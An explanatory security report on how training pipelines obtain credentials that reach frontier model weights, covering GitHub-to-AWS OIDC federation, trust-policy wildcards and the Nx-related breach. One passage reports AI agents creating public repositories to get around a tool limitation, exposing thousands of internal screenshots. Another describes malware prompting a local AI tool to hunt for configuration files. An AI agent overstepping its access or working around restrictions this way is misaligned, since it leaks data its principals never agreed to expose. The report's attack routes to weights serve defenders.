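# How training pipelines get access to frontier model weights, and how that access is secured

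## What a training pipeline does and which credentials it needs

A training pipeline is the chain of automated jobs that turns source code and data into a trained AI model. For a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, the pipeline runs for weeks or months on thousands of specialized processors, and most of its steps run unattended. One job builds the training program, another starts it on a cluster of machines, and the program saves its results to cloud storage as it runs. Each job has to present a credential, such as a password, a key or a token, to access the next system.

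The credentials matter because they can lead to the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds to an input. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a catalogue of security controls from an American research institute, describes weights as the "core intellectual property and operational logic" of an AI system. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable hardware can run the model without any monitoring or usage limits that the developer applies to its own service, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

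### Weights and checkpoints

A file of weights is large, but it is still something a person could carry. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so a model with one trillion weights (also called parameters) takes up

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes (TB).

That fits on a single ordinary disk. A network connection that carries ten gigabits per second moves it in about 27 minutes.

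The pipeline saves this file repeatedly during training. In a typical large run, all the machines work with the same version of the weights and update together, so one broken part can halt the whole cluster. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, cites 419 failures in 54 days when Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 16,000 processors. To avoid starting over after each failure, the training program regularly writes a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and the optimizer's state. The optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts the weights, and its state is the running statistics it needs to continue where it left off.

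Those statistics take up far more room than the model. MLCommons puts the checkpoint of a one-trillion-parameter model at 15 TB, of which 13.2 TB is optimizer state. (Slides from OpenSFS (2026), a group that supports open-source file systems, give 18 TB for the same benchmark.) The other 1.8 TB in the MLCommons figure is close to the 2 TB calculated above. A thief who only wants to run the model doesn't need the optimizer state, so a defender should plan for the theft of about 2 TB.

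How often the pipeline writes checkpoints affects how many copies there are to guard. MLCommons uses a rule of thumb of about 20 checkpoints between expected failures, which works out to one every 9.3 minutes on 16,000 processors and one every 1.5 minutes on 100,000. Intervals measured on real systems are longer. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) examined 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large runs on systems operated by Lockwood's employer, the storage company VAST Data. In one run with an 800-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint reached shared storage every 40 minutes. Lockwood's explanation is that the training machines save frequent checkpoints to their local disks and copy only some of them to shared storage.

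If that is right, the weights sit in two kinds of places during a run, and the shared store alone receives many copies (about 2,100 per run on average in Lockwood's sample). Some copies are more valuable than others, and a checkpoint from the last days of a run is very nearly the finished model.

### Identity, permission and the life of a credential

When a program requests a file from a cloud service, the service makes two checks. The first, authentication, uses a credential to establish who is making the request. The second, authorization, uses permissions to decide whether that person or program may do what it requested.

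Cloud platforms usually group permissions into named sets called roles, such as "training job" or "researcher", which a person or program can take on for a time. A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits. A credential that can only add files to one storage folder has a narrow scope, while one that can administer the whole storage account has a very broad one. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* include giving each application its own token and restricting its access to the minimum, so that a leak from one application does not expose what the others can access.

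Many cloud credentials are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard on the subject, defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use. The holder does not have to prove anything further to the service. A thief can copy the token and leave the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft.

Credentials also differ in how long they last. A static credential works until someone revokes or replaces it, so a copy found in an old file two years later may still grant access. A short-lived credential expires by itself, usually within minutes or hours, which gives a thief less time to use it. But the 27-minute figure above suggests that an hour is still long enough to copy a trillion-parameter model, if the thief has a fast connection and the credential allows reading the right folder.

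Standing access is permission that remains in place whether or not anyone is using it. A researcher who can get a new one-hour credential at any time, without asking anyone, has standing access even though each credential is short-lived.

### One change at an invented lab

Suppose a lab called Marlow is training a one-trillion-parameter model on a cluster in a commercial cloud. Marlow is fictional, but its setup is ordinary. It keeps its source code on GitHub, and one of its engineers has just improved how the training program loads data.

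The engineer commits the change and pushes it to GitHub using a personal access token stored on a laptop. The token grants read and write access to Marlow's code repositories, but no access to cloud resources.

Once a colleague has approved the change, Marlow's CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipeline starts to build, test and deploy the new code automatically. A build job starts on a runner, the machine that executes the pipeline's jobs. The job fetches the code with a token issued by GitHub, installs the outside libraries the training program needs, and packs everything into a container image, a bundle that runs the same way on any machine. It then publishes the image to Marlow's registry in the cloud, which requires a second credential with permission to write to the registry. At Marlow this is a static key that someone pasted into GitHub's settings when the lab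 was small. OIDC federation, in which the cloud accepts GitHub's signed statement about the job and issues a short-lived credential, would make the key unnecessary.

Next, a launch job sends the cluster's scheduler a request to run the new image on several thousand processors under the training role. The scheduler is the software that assigns work to machines. The launch job's token permits it to start jobs on the cluster.

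The machines then download the image with a credential that can only read the registry, and the training job begins. The job's role allows it to read the training data and write checkpoints. It must also be able to read checkpoints so that it can load the latest one after a failure. Because the job runs for weeks, any short-lived credential it receives at the start will expire before it finishes, so it needs its own identity to obtain new ones.

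Some days later, a researcher wants to check the model's progress. She signs in with a password and a second factor, takes on the research role, and loads a checkpoint in a notebook, an interactive document that runs code. The research role is convenient because it can read every checkpoint in the store at any time, but that gives anyone who holds it standing access to Marlow's most valuable files.

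Only the training job and the researcher hold credentials that open a checkpoint directly, but the other credentials can provide indirect access. Someone with the registry key can replace the image the training job is about to run, and the replacement will run with the training role's permissions. Someone with the launch token can start a new job under the same role. Even the engineer's token may be enough if a bad change passes Marlow's review process. A list of who may read the checkpoint store would therefore omit several of the credentials Marlow most needs to protect.

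### Where credentials lie in real systems

Marlow's static key has plenty of real counterparts. Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, surveys the places where credentials and weights turn up in machine-learning systems, drawing on his work with X-Force Red, an IBM team that attacks clients' systems at their request. (The conference entry, TROOPERS's *Becoming the Trainer* (2025), dates the research to June of that year.) He identifies four components of interest to an attacker:

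- Notebooks, which can contain credentials for other services and reveal which servers the researchers use.
- Cloud machines that run training code, where credentials often sit in environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts).
- Artifact storage, which holds the output of training runs, including weights.
- The model registry, which records the best-performing models and so helps an attacker choose which one to take.

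Hawkins's scenarios show how these connect. In one, the attacker finds an access token for a code repository on a shared drive and alters a training script. Automation like Marlow's then runs the new version, which gives the attacker control of a cloud machine and the credentials in its environment. In another, a notebook contains the password to a model-tracking server in plain text, and the password is enough to download models. In a third, the attacker needs only read-only permissions on Amazon's machine-learning and storage services. Read-only access is enough to steal weights, because anyone who can read them can copy them. Administrators tend to treat such access as the safe option, which it may be for a web server's configuration.

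Hawkins and his colleagues have carried out these scenarios against clients, so the routes are more than theoretical. The scenarios do not show how common the weaknesses are, or whether frontier developers share them. All of them also require the attacker to obtain a valid credential, which in several cases takes a phishing attack.

Credentials can leak even when engineers are careful. IBM's *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes* describes a flaw that Nitesh Surana of the security company Trend Micro found in Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, where the platform itself logged credentials in plain text in places such as file shares.

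Based on his findings, Hawkins recommends that notebooks fetch credentials from a secret manager (a service that stores them in encrypted form), that personal access tokens have expiry dates, and that storage accept connections only from known network addresses. He also suggests deleting old artifacts, which seems worthwhile for a lab that accumulates thousands of checkpoints per run, because it leaves fewer copies to steal.

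### Why a stolen credential is hard to notice

A storage service that receives a valid token will do what the token permits. MITRE's *Valid Accounts*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, notes that intruders with legitimate access may avoid malware because this makes them harder to detect. If a thief uses the Marlow researcher's session, the log will record that the research role read a checkpoint, just as it does when the researcher reads one.

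Defenders have to look for anything out of place, such as an unfamiliar network address or an unusual volume of data. Hawkins offers a search for Amazon's service that flags any identity that does three things from one address within 24 hours: lists the available models, looks up their details and downloads files. The rule is sensible, but a researcher choosing a checkpoint to test might do much the same. Rules like this should work better for automated jobs, which do a narrower range of things. Marlow's training job needs to read a checkpoint only when it restarts, and its build job never needs to.

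A company can detect a misused credential quickly and still be too late to prevent theft. In December 2022, someone used a machine account's token to copy repositories belonging to GitHub itself, according to Naked Security's *GitHub code-signing certificates stolen (but will be revoked this week)* (2023). GitHub noticed the next day and revoked the token, too late to stop the copying, and took nearly two months to work out what the copies contained.

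### Who might misuse the credentials

*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), a government guidance document, tells organizations to require a threat model from the developer of an AI system, which describes who might attack the system and how. Most threats to a training pipeline fall into four categories. In each category, attackers range in skill and money from a lone criminal to a state intelligence service.

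**A malicious dependency.** Marlow's build job installs libraries that strangers wrote, and the training image carries them into the cluster. If an attacker tampers with one, its code runs with the permissions of whichever job loads it, so the attacker does not need to steal a credential first. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* (2026), a Russian-language news report, describes a campaign that November in which attackers added a malicious installation script to 771 repositories. Such a script could run on a developer's own computer as well as on a server.

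Some insiders need access to do their jobs, and a few will abuse it. insider.gr's *Meta*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, reports that Meta dismissed dozens of workers over unauthorized access to users' accounts. Some had allegedly taken money to misuse an internal account-recovery tool. The case concerns user accounts rather than model weights, but the same problem applies to weights, because authentication doesn't stop insiders from misusing their own credentials.

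**An AI system that runs code in the cluster.** Labs increasingly let AI agents write and run software, and an agent usually acts with the credentials of the account that started it. An agent can leak data by accident. InternetUA's *Хакери викрали код Meta та дані 1500 людей через GitHub* (2026) mentions an investigation by Glow Labs, which found that agents had published more than 13,000 internal screenshots and recordings from over 300 organizations. The agents had created public repositories to get around a limitation of a command-line tool during code review. If a Marlow researcher asked an agent to debug a failed run from her own session, it could read every checkpoint that she can.

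The most familiar threat is an outsider with a stolen token, and automation has made this attack easier to carry out at scale. In the November 2026 campaign, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026), malware ran in more than 1,800 repositories and sent the attacker their pipeline secrets and cloud credentials. *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub* adds that the malware also tried to create new Amazon access keys and to change the rules on who may take on a role. This complicates the case for short-lived credentials, because a thief who steals one with broad enough scope can use it to create a longer-lasting credential before it expires.

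Meta suffered a theft of this kind in 2026, reported on October 13 in *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026). According to Cybernews' *Personal data stolen from Meta’s GitHub*, the attackers used an employee's stolen credential to open Meta's GitHub repositories and took mainly business data, including code for some of its products. Meta says its internal systems were not breached.

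The incident is weak evidence about the security of weights. Meta has reported the loss of code and personal data, not of a model, and a file of several terabytes is unlikely to be kept in a code repository. However, the assurance about internal systems is Meta's own. Meta also said that it had rotated, or replaced, secrets discovered in the affected repositories, so the code the attackers could reach contained credentials. In the statement that Cybernews quotes, Meta does not specify what those secrets gave access to. At Marlow, a thief who found a copy of the registry key in a code repository could use it to replace the training image until someone changed the key.

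## GitHub Actions and AWS: exchanging a job's identity for a temporary role

OIDC federation would let Marlow delete its static registry key. The exchange is between GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service, and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud platform. Suppose Marlow keeps its registry, cluster and checkpoint store on AWS.

### The exchange step by step

In GitHub Actions, a workflow is a file in a code repository that lists jobs and the events that start them. Before any job can use the exchange, an administrator registers GitHub as an identity provider in the company's AWS account and writes a trust policy for each role. From then on, a job that needs AWS goes through these steps:

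1. The job requests a token from GitHub's OIDC provider, the service that issues identity tokens. To make the request, it uses an address and a bearer token that GitHub has placed in the runner's environment variables.
2. GitHub writes a set of facts about the job, called claims, into a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is a short text document with a digital signature. It signs the token with a private key.
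3. The job sends the token to AWS's Security Token Service (STS), together with the name of the role it wants. As AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* explains, this call requires no AWS credential, because the token identifies the caller.
4. STS checks the signature with GitHub's public key, checks that the token has not expired, and compares the claims with the role's trust policy.
5. If everything matches, STS returns an access key ID, a secret access key and a session token. The job uses all three to sign its requests to AWS. Anyone who copies them can do the same until they expire.

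GitHub only issues the token if the workflow grants the job a permission named `id-token: write`. Despite its name, the permission lets the job fetch an identity token and does not give it write access to anything else, according to GitHub's *OpenID Connect reference*. GitHub also publishes a sample workflow in which a ready-made AWS component carries out the whole exchange, so teams do not have to write the code themselves.

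### Compared with a stored key

With a static key, someone creates the credential in the cloud and then, as GitHub describes it, duplicates it in GitHub as a secret. The workflow presents the same secret every time it runs. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (Avirneni, 2025) lists the usual problems with such keys. They tend to have broader permissions than any one job needs, and they often persist in logs or command history. Replacing one means finding every pipeline that uses it. When several pipelines share a key, an investigator also struggles to tell which one made a given request.

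Once Marlow has switched to federation and deleted the key, GitHub's settings no longer contain a key to steal. A thief has to run code in a job that satisfies the trust policy, or copy the temporary keys out of a running job and use them before they expire. Both are harder than finding a key in a file, but an attacker who has already got into the pipeline could still do either.

Federation also improves the access records. At each exchange, AWS can log the token's subject, which identifies the repository and usually the branch or environment. The log also contains a session name, but this is weaker evidence because the caller chooses it.

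If Marlow gave its new role all the old key's permissions, a thief with a temporary credential could do just as much damage until it expired. The breach that followed the compromise of Nx, a software build tool, involved a temporary credential with too many permissions.

### What the token contains

Suppose Marlow's GitHub organization is `marlow-lab` and its training code is in a repository named `trainer`. A job that publishes a new training image might receive a token with the claims below. (The full token contains more, including its time of issue, its expiry time and a unique identifier.)

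| Claim | Value in Marlow's token | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | the address of `token.actions.githubusercontent.com` | Issuer: the service that signed the token |
| `aud` | `sts.amazonaws.com` | Audience: the service that should accept the token |
| `sub` | `repo:marlow-lab@40017/trainer@88231:environment:release` | Subject: the job's identity in one string |
| `repository_id` | `88231` | The repository's permanent number |
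| `ref` | `refs/heads/main` | The branch or tag that started the workflow |
| `environment` | `release` | The environment that the job uses |
| `workflow_ref` | `marlow-lab/trainer/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/heads/main` | The workflow file and its branch |
| `job_workflow_ref` | `marlow-lab/pipelines/.github/workflows/publish.yml@refs/heads/main` | The reusable workflow file that defines this job |

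A GitHub environment is a named target, such as "release" or "production", that administrators can attach rules to. A reusable workflow is one that other workflows can call. In this example, Marlow's security team keeps a reusable workflow for publishing an image in a separate repository, `pipelines`, and the workflow in `trainer` calls it.

Most trust policies depend on the subject claim, whose form varies with the job. By default, it starts with the repository. If the job uses an environment, the environment's name comes next. If it doesn't, and a pull request (a proposed change) started the workflow, the subject ends in `pull_request`. The subject contains the branch or tag only when neither case applies.

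So Marlow's subject above does not mention a branch. A trust policy that tested only this subject would accept the job from any branch that can use the `release` environment, and by default an engineer can use an environment by adding one line to a workflow file. Both AWS's *Create a role for OpenID Connect federation (console)* and GitHub's guide therefore recommend rules that restrict which branches can use an environment. (GitHub can also hold such a job until a person approves it.)

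### The 2026 change to the default subject

Until 2026, the default subject contained only names, without the numbers after the @ signs. If Marlow gave up the name `marlow-lab`, a stranger could register it, create a repository called `trainer` and obtain tokens with the same subject that Marlow's jobs used to have. Any AWS role that still accepted the old subject would accept the stranger's jobs. The old format therefore did not meet the OpenID Connect standard, which requires that a subject never be reassigned to a new owner.

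GitHub (2026) announced in April that the default subject would include permanent numbers for the owner and the repository:

- Old format: `repo:marlow-lab/trainer:ref:refs/heads/main`
- New format: `repo:marlow-lab@40017/trainer@88231:ref:refs/heads/main`

Repositories created, renamed or transferred after July 15, 2026 use the new format automatically. Other repositories keep the old format unless someone opts in, and the change does not apply to GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines. Many existing trust policies therefore still rely on names alone.

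GitHub's first version of the new format joined the names and numbers with a hyphen. *Sleeper Squats*, by the software security company BoostSecurity, describes how an attacker could have exploited this. Hyphens are legal in GitHub names, so a stranger could register an organization named `marlow-lab-40017`, create a repository named `trainer-88231` inside it, and leave both on the old format. If Marlow later opted in to the new format and copied its new subject into its trust policy, the stranger's jobs would have the same subject. In June, before the new format became automatic, GitHub replaced the hyphen with @ because @ cannot appear in user or repository names.

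The flaw came from a single character in a security improvement. AWS compares text, so it cannot distinguish two repositories that produce the same text.

### Two roles for Marlow

An AWS role has two main policies. The trust policy determines who can take on the role, and the permissions policy determines what the role can do. Marlow creates one role for publishing images and another for launching runs. The trust policy for the publishing role names GitHub as the identity provider, permits the exchange described above, and sets four conditions, all of which must hold:

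| Claim that AWS tests | Value that the policy requires |
|---|---|
| `aud` | `sts.amazonaws.com` |
| `sub` | `repo:marlow-lab@40017/trainer@88231:environment:release` |
| `ref` | `refs/heads/main` |
| `job_workflow_ref` | `marlow-lab/pipelines/.github/workflows/publish.yml@refs/heads/main` |

The audience condition stops someone from reusing a token meant for a different service, but it doesn't separate Marlow's jobs from a stranger's, so the subject condition has to do that. *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions*, from the cloud security company Wiz, points out that GitHub recommends the same audience value to every AWS customer. A job can also choose its own audience when it requests a token.

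The last two conditions check what the subject doesn't cover. One requires the job to run from the main branch. The other requires the job to be defined in the security team's file, so an engineer cannot take on the role by writing a new workflow in `trainer`.

AWS has only supported policies of this kind since February 2026, when it announced that trust policies could test claims specific to GitHub (AWS, 2026). GitHub's guide to AWS has a note to the contrary, which is now out of date. Akaike (2026), in *[Update] AWS STS now supports provider-specific claim validation*, explains that the change was useful because the default subject contains either the branch or the environment, so a policy that could test only the subject could not require both. Teams often fell back on a wildcard that accepted everything in the repository.

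The permissions policies can be short, because a new AWS role starts with no permissions. The publishing role can sign in to the registry and upload images to one repository. The launching role can submit jobs to the cluster's scheduler. Its trust policy differs from the publishing role's only in naming the `launch` environment and the `launch.yml` file. Neither role has any permission on the checkpoint store, so neither can read, list or copy a checkpoint.

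The launching role needs one more permission. To start a training job, it must hand the training role to the service that runs the machines, which AWS treats as a separate action called PassRole. If Marlow let the launching role pass any role to any service, someone who controlled the launching role could start a machine with administrator rights. Marlow should allow it to pass only the training role. AWS's list of condition keys also includes one that restricts which service can receive the role, although some services do not support it.

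Even then, both roles offer the same indirect routes to the weights as the old registry key and launch token. Marlow can add steps to these routes, for example by having the scheduler accept only images that a separate check has approved. It cannot close them by restricting the roles' permissions, because the roles must be able to publish code and start runs.

### How a wildcard admits the wrong job

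Marlow's policy tests each claim with `StringEquals`, which requires an exact match. AWS also offers `StringLike`, in which an asterisk matches any sequence of characters. The following table shows what different subject conditions would accept under `StringLike`. It uses the old subject format, which is easier to read and still used by older repositories.

| Subject condition | Jobs that match |
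|---|---|
| `repo:marlow-lab/trainer:ref:refs/heads/main` | Jobs on the main branch of `trainer` that use no environment |
| `repo:marlow-lab/trainer:*` | Jobs from any branch, tag, pull request or environment in `trainer` |
| `repo:marlow-lab/train*` | The same, plus jobs in any other Marlow repository whose name starts with "train", such as `training-tutorial` |
| `repo:marlow-lab/*` | Jobs in every repository that Marlow owns |
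| `repo:marlow-lab*` | Jobs in Marlow's repositories and in those of any organization whose name starts the same way, such as `marlow-labs` |

The second row names the right repository, but with the wildcard, Marlow's code review no longer protects the role. An engineer can usually push a new branch without anyone's approval, so someone who stole the token from the Marlow engineer's laptop could push a branch with an altered build script. If the workflow runs on every branch, the job would take on the role before a colleague had seen the change. Terrateam, a vendor of infrastructure automation, warns in its documentation of a similar attack in which a malicious pull request adds or modifies a workflow file.

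Under the condition in the fourth row, the role is only as secure as the weakest repository in the organization, which could be an intern's experiment from two years ago. This condition is easy to create by accident, because AWS's form for setting up a GitHub role requires only the organization's name. If the administrator leaves the repository and branch blank, the form fills in a wildcard for each.

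The condition in the last row is missing a slash, so strangers can gain access by registering `marlow-labs`. The new subject format gives some protection if the administrator writes out the numbers. A condition such as `repo:marlow-lab@*/trainer@*:*` matches any number, so it brings back the problem of recycled names that GitHub introduced the numbers to solve.

AWS catches only the most basic form of the mistake. When an administrator creates or changes a role that accepts GitHub's tokens, AWS rejects the trust policy if the subject condition is missing or is only a wildcard. By that description, every condition in the table would pass. AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers* adds that AWS does not check existing policies until someone modifies them. A role set up years ago with only an audience condition may therefore still accept a job from any repository on GitHub.

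(AWS's pages differ on whether a test of `job_workflow_ref` can replace the test of the subject. The page on identity-provider controls, in its edition for AWS's China regions, accepts either. Akaike got an error when he left the subject out. A policy that tests both satisfies either rule.)

A wildcard in the subject is less dangerous if other conditions narrow the match. Akaike gives an example in which the subject ends in an asterisk but separate conditions require one repository, the main branch and the production environment. AWS recommends testing permanent numbers, such as `repository_id`, rather than names. A company can also test these claims in a resource control policy, which applies a limit across all its AWS accounts. Marlow could use one to refuse every GitHub token from outside organization 40017, which would limit the damage if any of its teams wrote a careless trust policy.

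### How long a session lasts and what can narrow it

A session under a role lasts one hour by default. A job can request as little as 15 minutes or as much as the role's maximum, which an administrator sets between 1 and 12 hours. STS rejects requests for longer sessions. If the job then uses its temporary credentials to take on a second role, which AWS calls role chaining, AWS limits the second session to one hour.

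At the 27 minutes per copy calculated earlier, a thief with read access to the checkpoint store could copy Marlow's weights twice in a default session. A 15-minute session allows about 1.1 TB, a little over half of the weights, and a 12-hour session allows 54 TB.

The caller also chooses how long the session lasts, up to the role's maximum. An administrator cannot set that maximum below one hour, so malicious code inside a job can request a full hour even if Marlow's own workflow only requests 15 minutes. The code can also repeat the exchange for as long as the job runs. Short sessions mainly help when credentials leak into a log or a saved file and are found after they expire.

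(The launch job can finish within its session. The training job can't, and SPIFFE, a standard for workload identity, can give it an identity of its own.)

AWS has two further mechanisms for narrowing what a session can do. One is a permissions boundary, a policy that an administrator attaches to a role to set the maximum permissions it can have. The boundary grants no permissions by itself. If the boundary on Marlow's publishing role covers only the registry, and an engineer later gives the role full access to storage, the role still can't read a checkpoint. An administrator can also let a team create new roles but require each one to have a particular boundary.

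A session policy is narrower still, because it applies to a single session. The job passes it to STS during the exchange, either as text of up to 2,048 characters or as references to as many as ten existing policies. Marlow's publishing job could use one to limit its credentials to the image repository it is about to update, even if the role covers several. An action must be permitted at every level, so the permissions of a session are the intersection of the three sets:

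session permissions = role's permissions ∩ permissions boundary ∩ session policy.

A session policy limits what a thief can do with credentials copied after the exchange, but malicious code that performs its own exchange can leave the policy out. The permissions boundary applies in both cases, so Marlow should rely on the boundary for protection and treat the session policy as a useful extra.

### The same exchange on Google Cloud and Azure

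Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure can also accept GitHub's tokens. Google Cloud does this through Workload Identity Federation, and Azure through federated identity credentials in Entra, Microsoft's identity service. On Google Cloud an administrator writes the test as an expression, such as `assertion.sub=='repo:marlow-lab/trainer:ref:refs/heads/main'`, while on Azure they enter the subject itself. Recycled names are a problem on Azure too. According to the British Ministry of Justice's *GitHub Actions OIDC Immutable Subject Claims*, Microsoft recommends moving existing credentials to the new subject format. Avirneni notes that each cloud has its own claims and trust model, which makes it hard for a company that uses several clouds to apply one rule across them.

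### Malicious code inside an authorized job

STS checks where a job came from but has no information about what the job's code does, so a tampered library in Marlow's build job can obtain the same credentials as the legitimate code. Every claim in the token is true, so a stricter trust policy would not help.

Defenders can reduce the amount of untrusted code that runs in jobs that can get credentials. A workflow can grant `id-token: write` to a single job instead of all of them, so Marlow could split its build in two. The first job would install the outside libraries and build the image, with no access to AWS. The second would upload the finished image and would be the only job able to request a token. A tampered library in the first job would then have no token to exchange for an AWS role.

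This works only if the second job stays simple. If `publish.yml` runs a script from the `trainer` repository, anyone who can change that script controls the job. The condition on `job_workflow_ref` will still hold, because it identifies the workflow file, not the scripts the file runs. Third-party components in the workflow need the same care. GitHub's sample workflow for AWS refers to AWS's login component by the identifier of one exact version, so later changes to the component do not take effect until someone updates the reference.

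Splitting the build protects the publishing credential, but the tampered library is still in the image. When the training job starts, the library runs under the training role, which can read checkpoints. This is the more serious problem for a lab whose main concern is its weights, and the exchange between GitHub and AWS does not prevent it.

Avirneni (2025), in *Decoupling Identity from Access*, argues that the weakness lies in mapping an identity directly to a role, because AWS then grants access whenever the identity matches, whatever the circumstances. He proposes a credential broker, a service between the job and the cloud that checks the job's identity and then applies further rules, such as whether someone has recorded an approval for this deployment, before it issues a credential. This would help against an attacker who triggers a job at an odd time or without approval, but much less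 against a malicious library in an approved release, because the release would still pass the broker's checks. Avirneni acknowledges that a compromised broker becomes a single point of failure. His paper proposes a design but doesn't test it, so it is hard to say how much a broker would add in practice.

### When pipelines change

Trust policies also fail when a team rearranges its work, because claims such as the subject and the branch depend on that arrangement. Avirneni calls this claim fragility. If Marlow renames `trainer`, moves `publish.yml` to another folder or adds an environment to a job that had none, the token no longer matches and STS refuses the exchange. Since July 2026, renaming a repository that still uses the old subject format has also switched it to the new one, so the subject changes in two ways. A large company may have hundreds of roles, each with its own conditions.

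These failures are safe only in the sense that the job gets no credentials. The danger is that an engineer under pressure to restore a broken release may replace the end of the subject with an asterisk, which loosens the check, and there is little reason for anyone to tighten it later.

Permanent numbers solve part of the problem, because `repository_id` stays the same when a repository is renamed, but they don't help with branches, environments or workflow files. GitHub can also add to the subject a label that administrators assign to repositories, such as `data_classification`. One policy then covers every repository with that label, even if the repository moves. A subject containing only a label wouldn't identify the organization, and a stranger could use the same label, so the policy should also check `repository_owner_id`.

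When Marlow plans a change, the order of the steps matters most. GitHub's settings can show the new subject before the switch, and GitHub recommends updating the cloud's conditions before customizing a subject. An AWS condition can list several accepted values, so Marlow can add the new subject, rename the repository, confirm that a job still gets its credentials, and then delete the old entry. The deletion is easy to forget because nothing stops working without it. But if the old entry contains only names, and Marlow has given up its organization's name, whoever registers that name next can take on the role.

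## The breach that followed the Nx compromise: a temporary credential with too much power

In 2025, an intruder used the credential exchange between GitHub and AWS to take over a company's cloud systems. The company's pipeline obtained temporary AWS credentials through OIDC federation, as Marlow's now does, but the intruder still had administrator rights less than 72 hours after the first theft. Mandiant, Google's security business, handled the response. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes the attack without naming the company.

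### From an editor plugin to the cloud

The breach began with Nx, a third-party build tool that developers install from npm, a registry of JavaScript packages. An unknown group compromised Nx on August 24, 2025. According to The Hacker News (2026), the group exploited a vulnerable workflow that a pull request could trigger, obtained a token with elevated privileges, and published altered versions of the package. These contained a postinstall script, which runs automatically when someone installs or updates a package. The script launched QUIETVAULT, a program that steals credentials.

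An employee at the company opened a code editor with the Nx Console plugin, which triggered an update and ran QUIETVAULT. The malware stole the employee's GitHub personal access token and uploaded it to a public GitHub repository. It also tried to prompt an AI tool already on the machine to act as a file-search agent and list configuration files. Later that day, the group behind the malware used the token to make its first requests to the company's GitHub environment.

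Two days after the theft, a group that Google calls UNC6426 began exploring that environment. ("UNC" stands for "uncategorized", Google's label for activity it has not yet tied to a known group.) Google does not say whether UNC6426 also compromised Nx. The group could have obtained the token without doing so, because it was a bearer token in a public repository, where anyone could copy and use it.

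UNC6426 used Nord Stream, a legitimate open-source tool that extracts secrets from CI/CD systems by deploying malicious pipelines. This exposed the credentials of a GitHub service account, an account for automation rather than a person. On the third day after the theft, UNC6426 used the service account to obtain temporary AWS credentials for a role named `Github-Actions-CloudFormation`, which gave it a foothold in the company's production environment.

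It then created a role with full administrator rights and used it to copy files out of Amazon's storage service, shut down production servers and databases, and decrypt application keys. It also renamed all of the company's internal GitHub repositories and made them public. The company detected the activity three days after the initial compromise and, according to Google Cloud, contained the incident quickly.

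A lab should probably assume that it will lose a developer's token this way at some point. In May 2026 attackers compromised Nx Console itself. StepSecurity (2026), a company that sells pipeline security, reports that the malicious version reached a GitHub employee's device and led to the theft of about 3,800 internal repositories.

### A role that could create other roles

CloudFormation is an AWS service that builds cloud resources, such as servers, databases and roles, from a template file. Each set of resources it builds is called a stack. A company can let a pipeline build its stacks, and because new servers usually need their own roles, it is convenient to let the pipeline's role create roles. Google does not say why this company's role had that permission, but this is the usual reason.

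UNC6426 deployed a stack whose only purpose was to create a role and attach AWS's ready-made administrator policy to it. AWS requires the caller to acknowledge that a stack may create roles. The caller does this in the same request that deploys the stack, so the requirement prevents accidents but doesn't stop an intruder.

This is privilege escalation, the use of limited access to gain broader access. It also removed the time limit, since the temporary credential would have expired after an hour under AWS's default settings, while the new role had no expiry date. Whoever creates a role also writes its trust policy, which sets who can use the role. Google has not published the policy that UNC6426 wrote, but an intruder in this position could name their own AWS account and come back whenever they liked.

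Permission to create roles and attach any policy to them therefore amounts to administrator rights, even if the permissions policy grants little else. The formula given earlier for a session's permissions covers only what the session can do directly. Those limits don't apply to a role that the session creates unless an administrator has required them to.

Marlow's publishing and launching roles cannot create new roles. But if Marlow created them through a third pipeline that manages its cloud resources, that pipeline's role could grant itself access to every checkpoint.

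Google Cloud recommends that a deployment account not be able to create roles, and that an account which only updates existing infrastructure be allowed to update stacks but not create them. The second recommendation is weak on its own, because an update can add a new role to an existing stack. The account must also lose its permissions to create roles and attach policies, or someone must approve each use of them.

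### Five controls tested against the sequence

Google says that without the standing permission to create administrator roles, the attacker would have been "significantly delayed or blocked entirely". The verdicts below go beyond Google's findings and are this report's own analysis. Each comes from comparing a control with the published attack sequence, and some depend on details Google left out, such as the trust policy of the pipeline's role.

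| Control | Likely effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter token life | Slows the attack at most | Creating a role takes one request, and a job can obtain new credentials |
| Narrower trust policy | May stop it | The intruder would need to change approved code on the main branch |
| Permissions boundary | Stops the escalation | AWS would refuse the new role or limit what it could do |
| Separate account for sensitive storage | Protects the files, with exceptions | Administrator rights in one AWS account do not extend to another by default |
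| Alert on new administrator roles | Slows the attack, or limits the damage | The role already exists when the alert goes out |

Shortening the AWS credential's lifetime would have made little difference, since even the 15-minute minimum is long enough to create a role. Shortening the GitHub token's lifetime might have helped slightly more. UNC6426 started work two days after the theft, so a 24-hour token would have expired by then, but the first group used the token on the day it was stolen. Few developers would accept replacing a token every day, and a 30-day token stolen at a random point in its lifetime has only about a 1 in 15 chance of expiring within two days. Limiting the token to a few repositories, which Google also recommends, would have helped more.

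It is harder to judge whether a narrow trust policy would have helped. Marlow's policy requires a pipeline to run from the main branch and use a workflow file that belongs to the security team. A malicious pipeline on a new branch would fail both conditions, so UNC6426 would have had to get its code into an approved file. It is unknown whether the service account could do that without another person's approval. Companies sometimes exempt automation accounts from review so that routine updates go through, and such an exemption would have left the narrow policy with very little effect.

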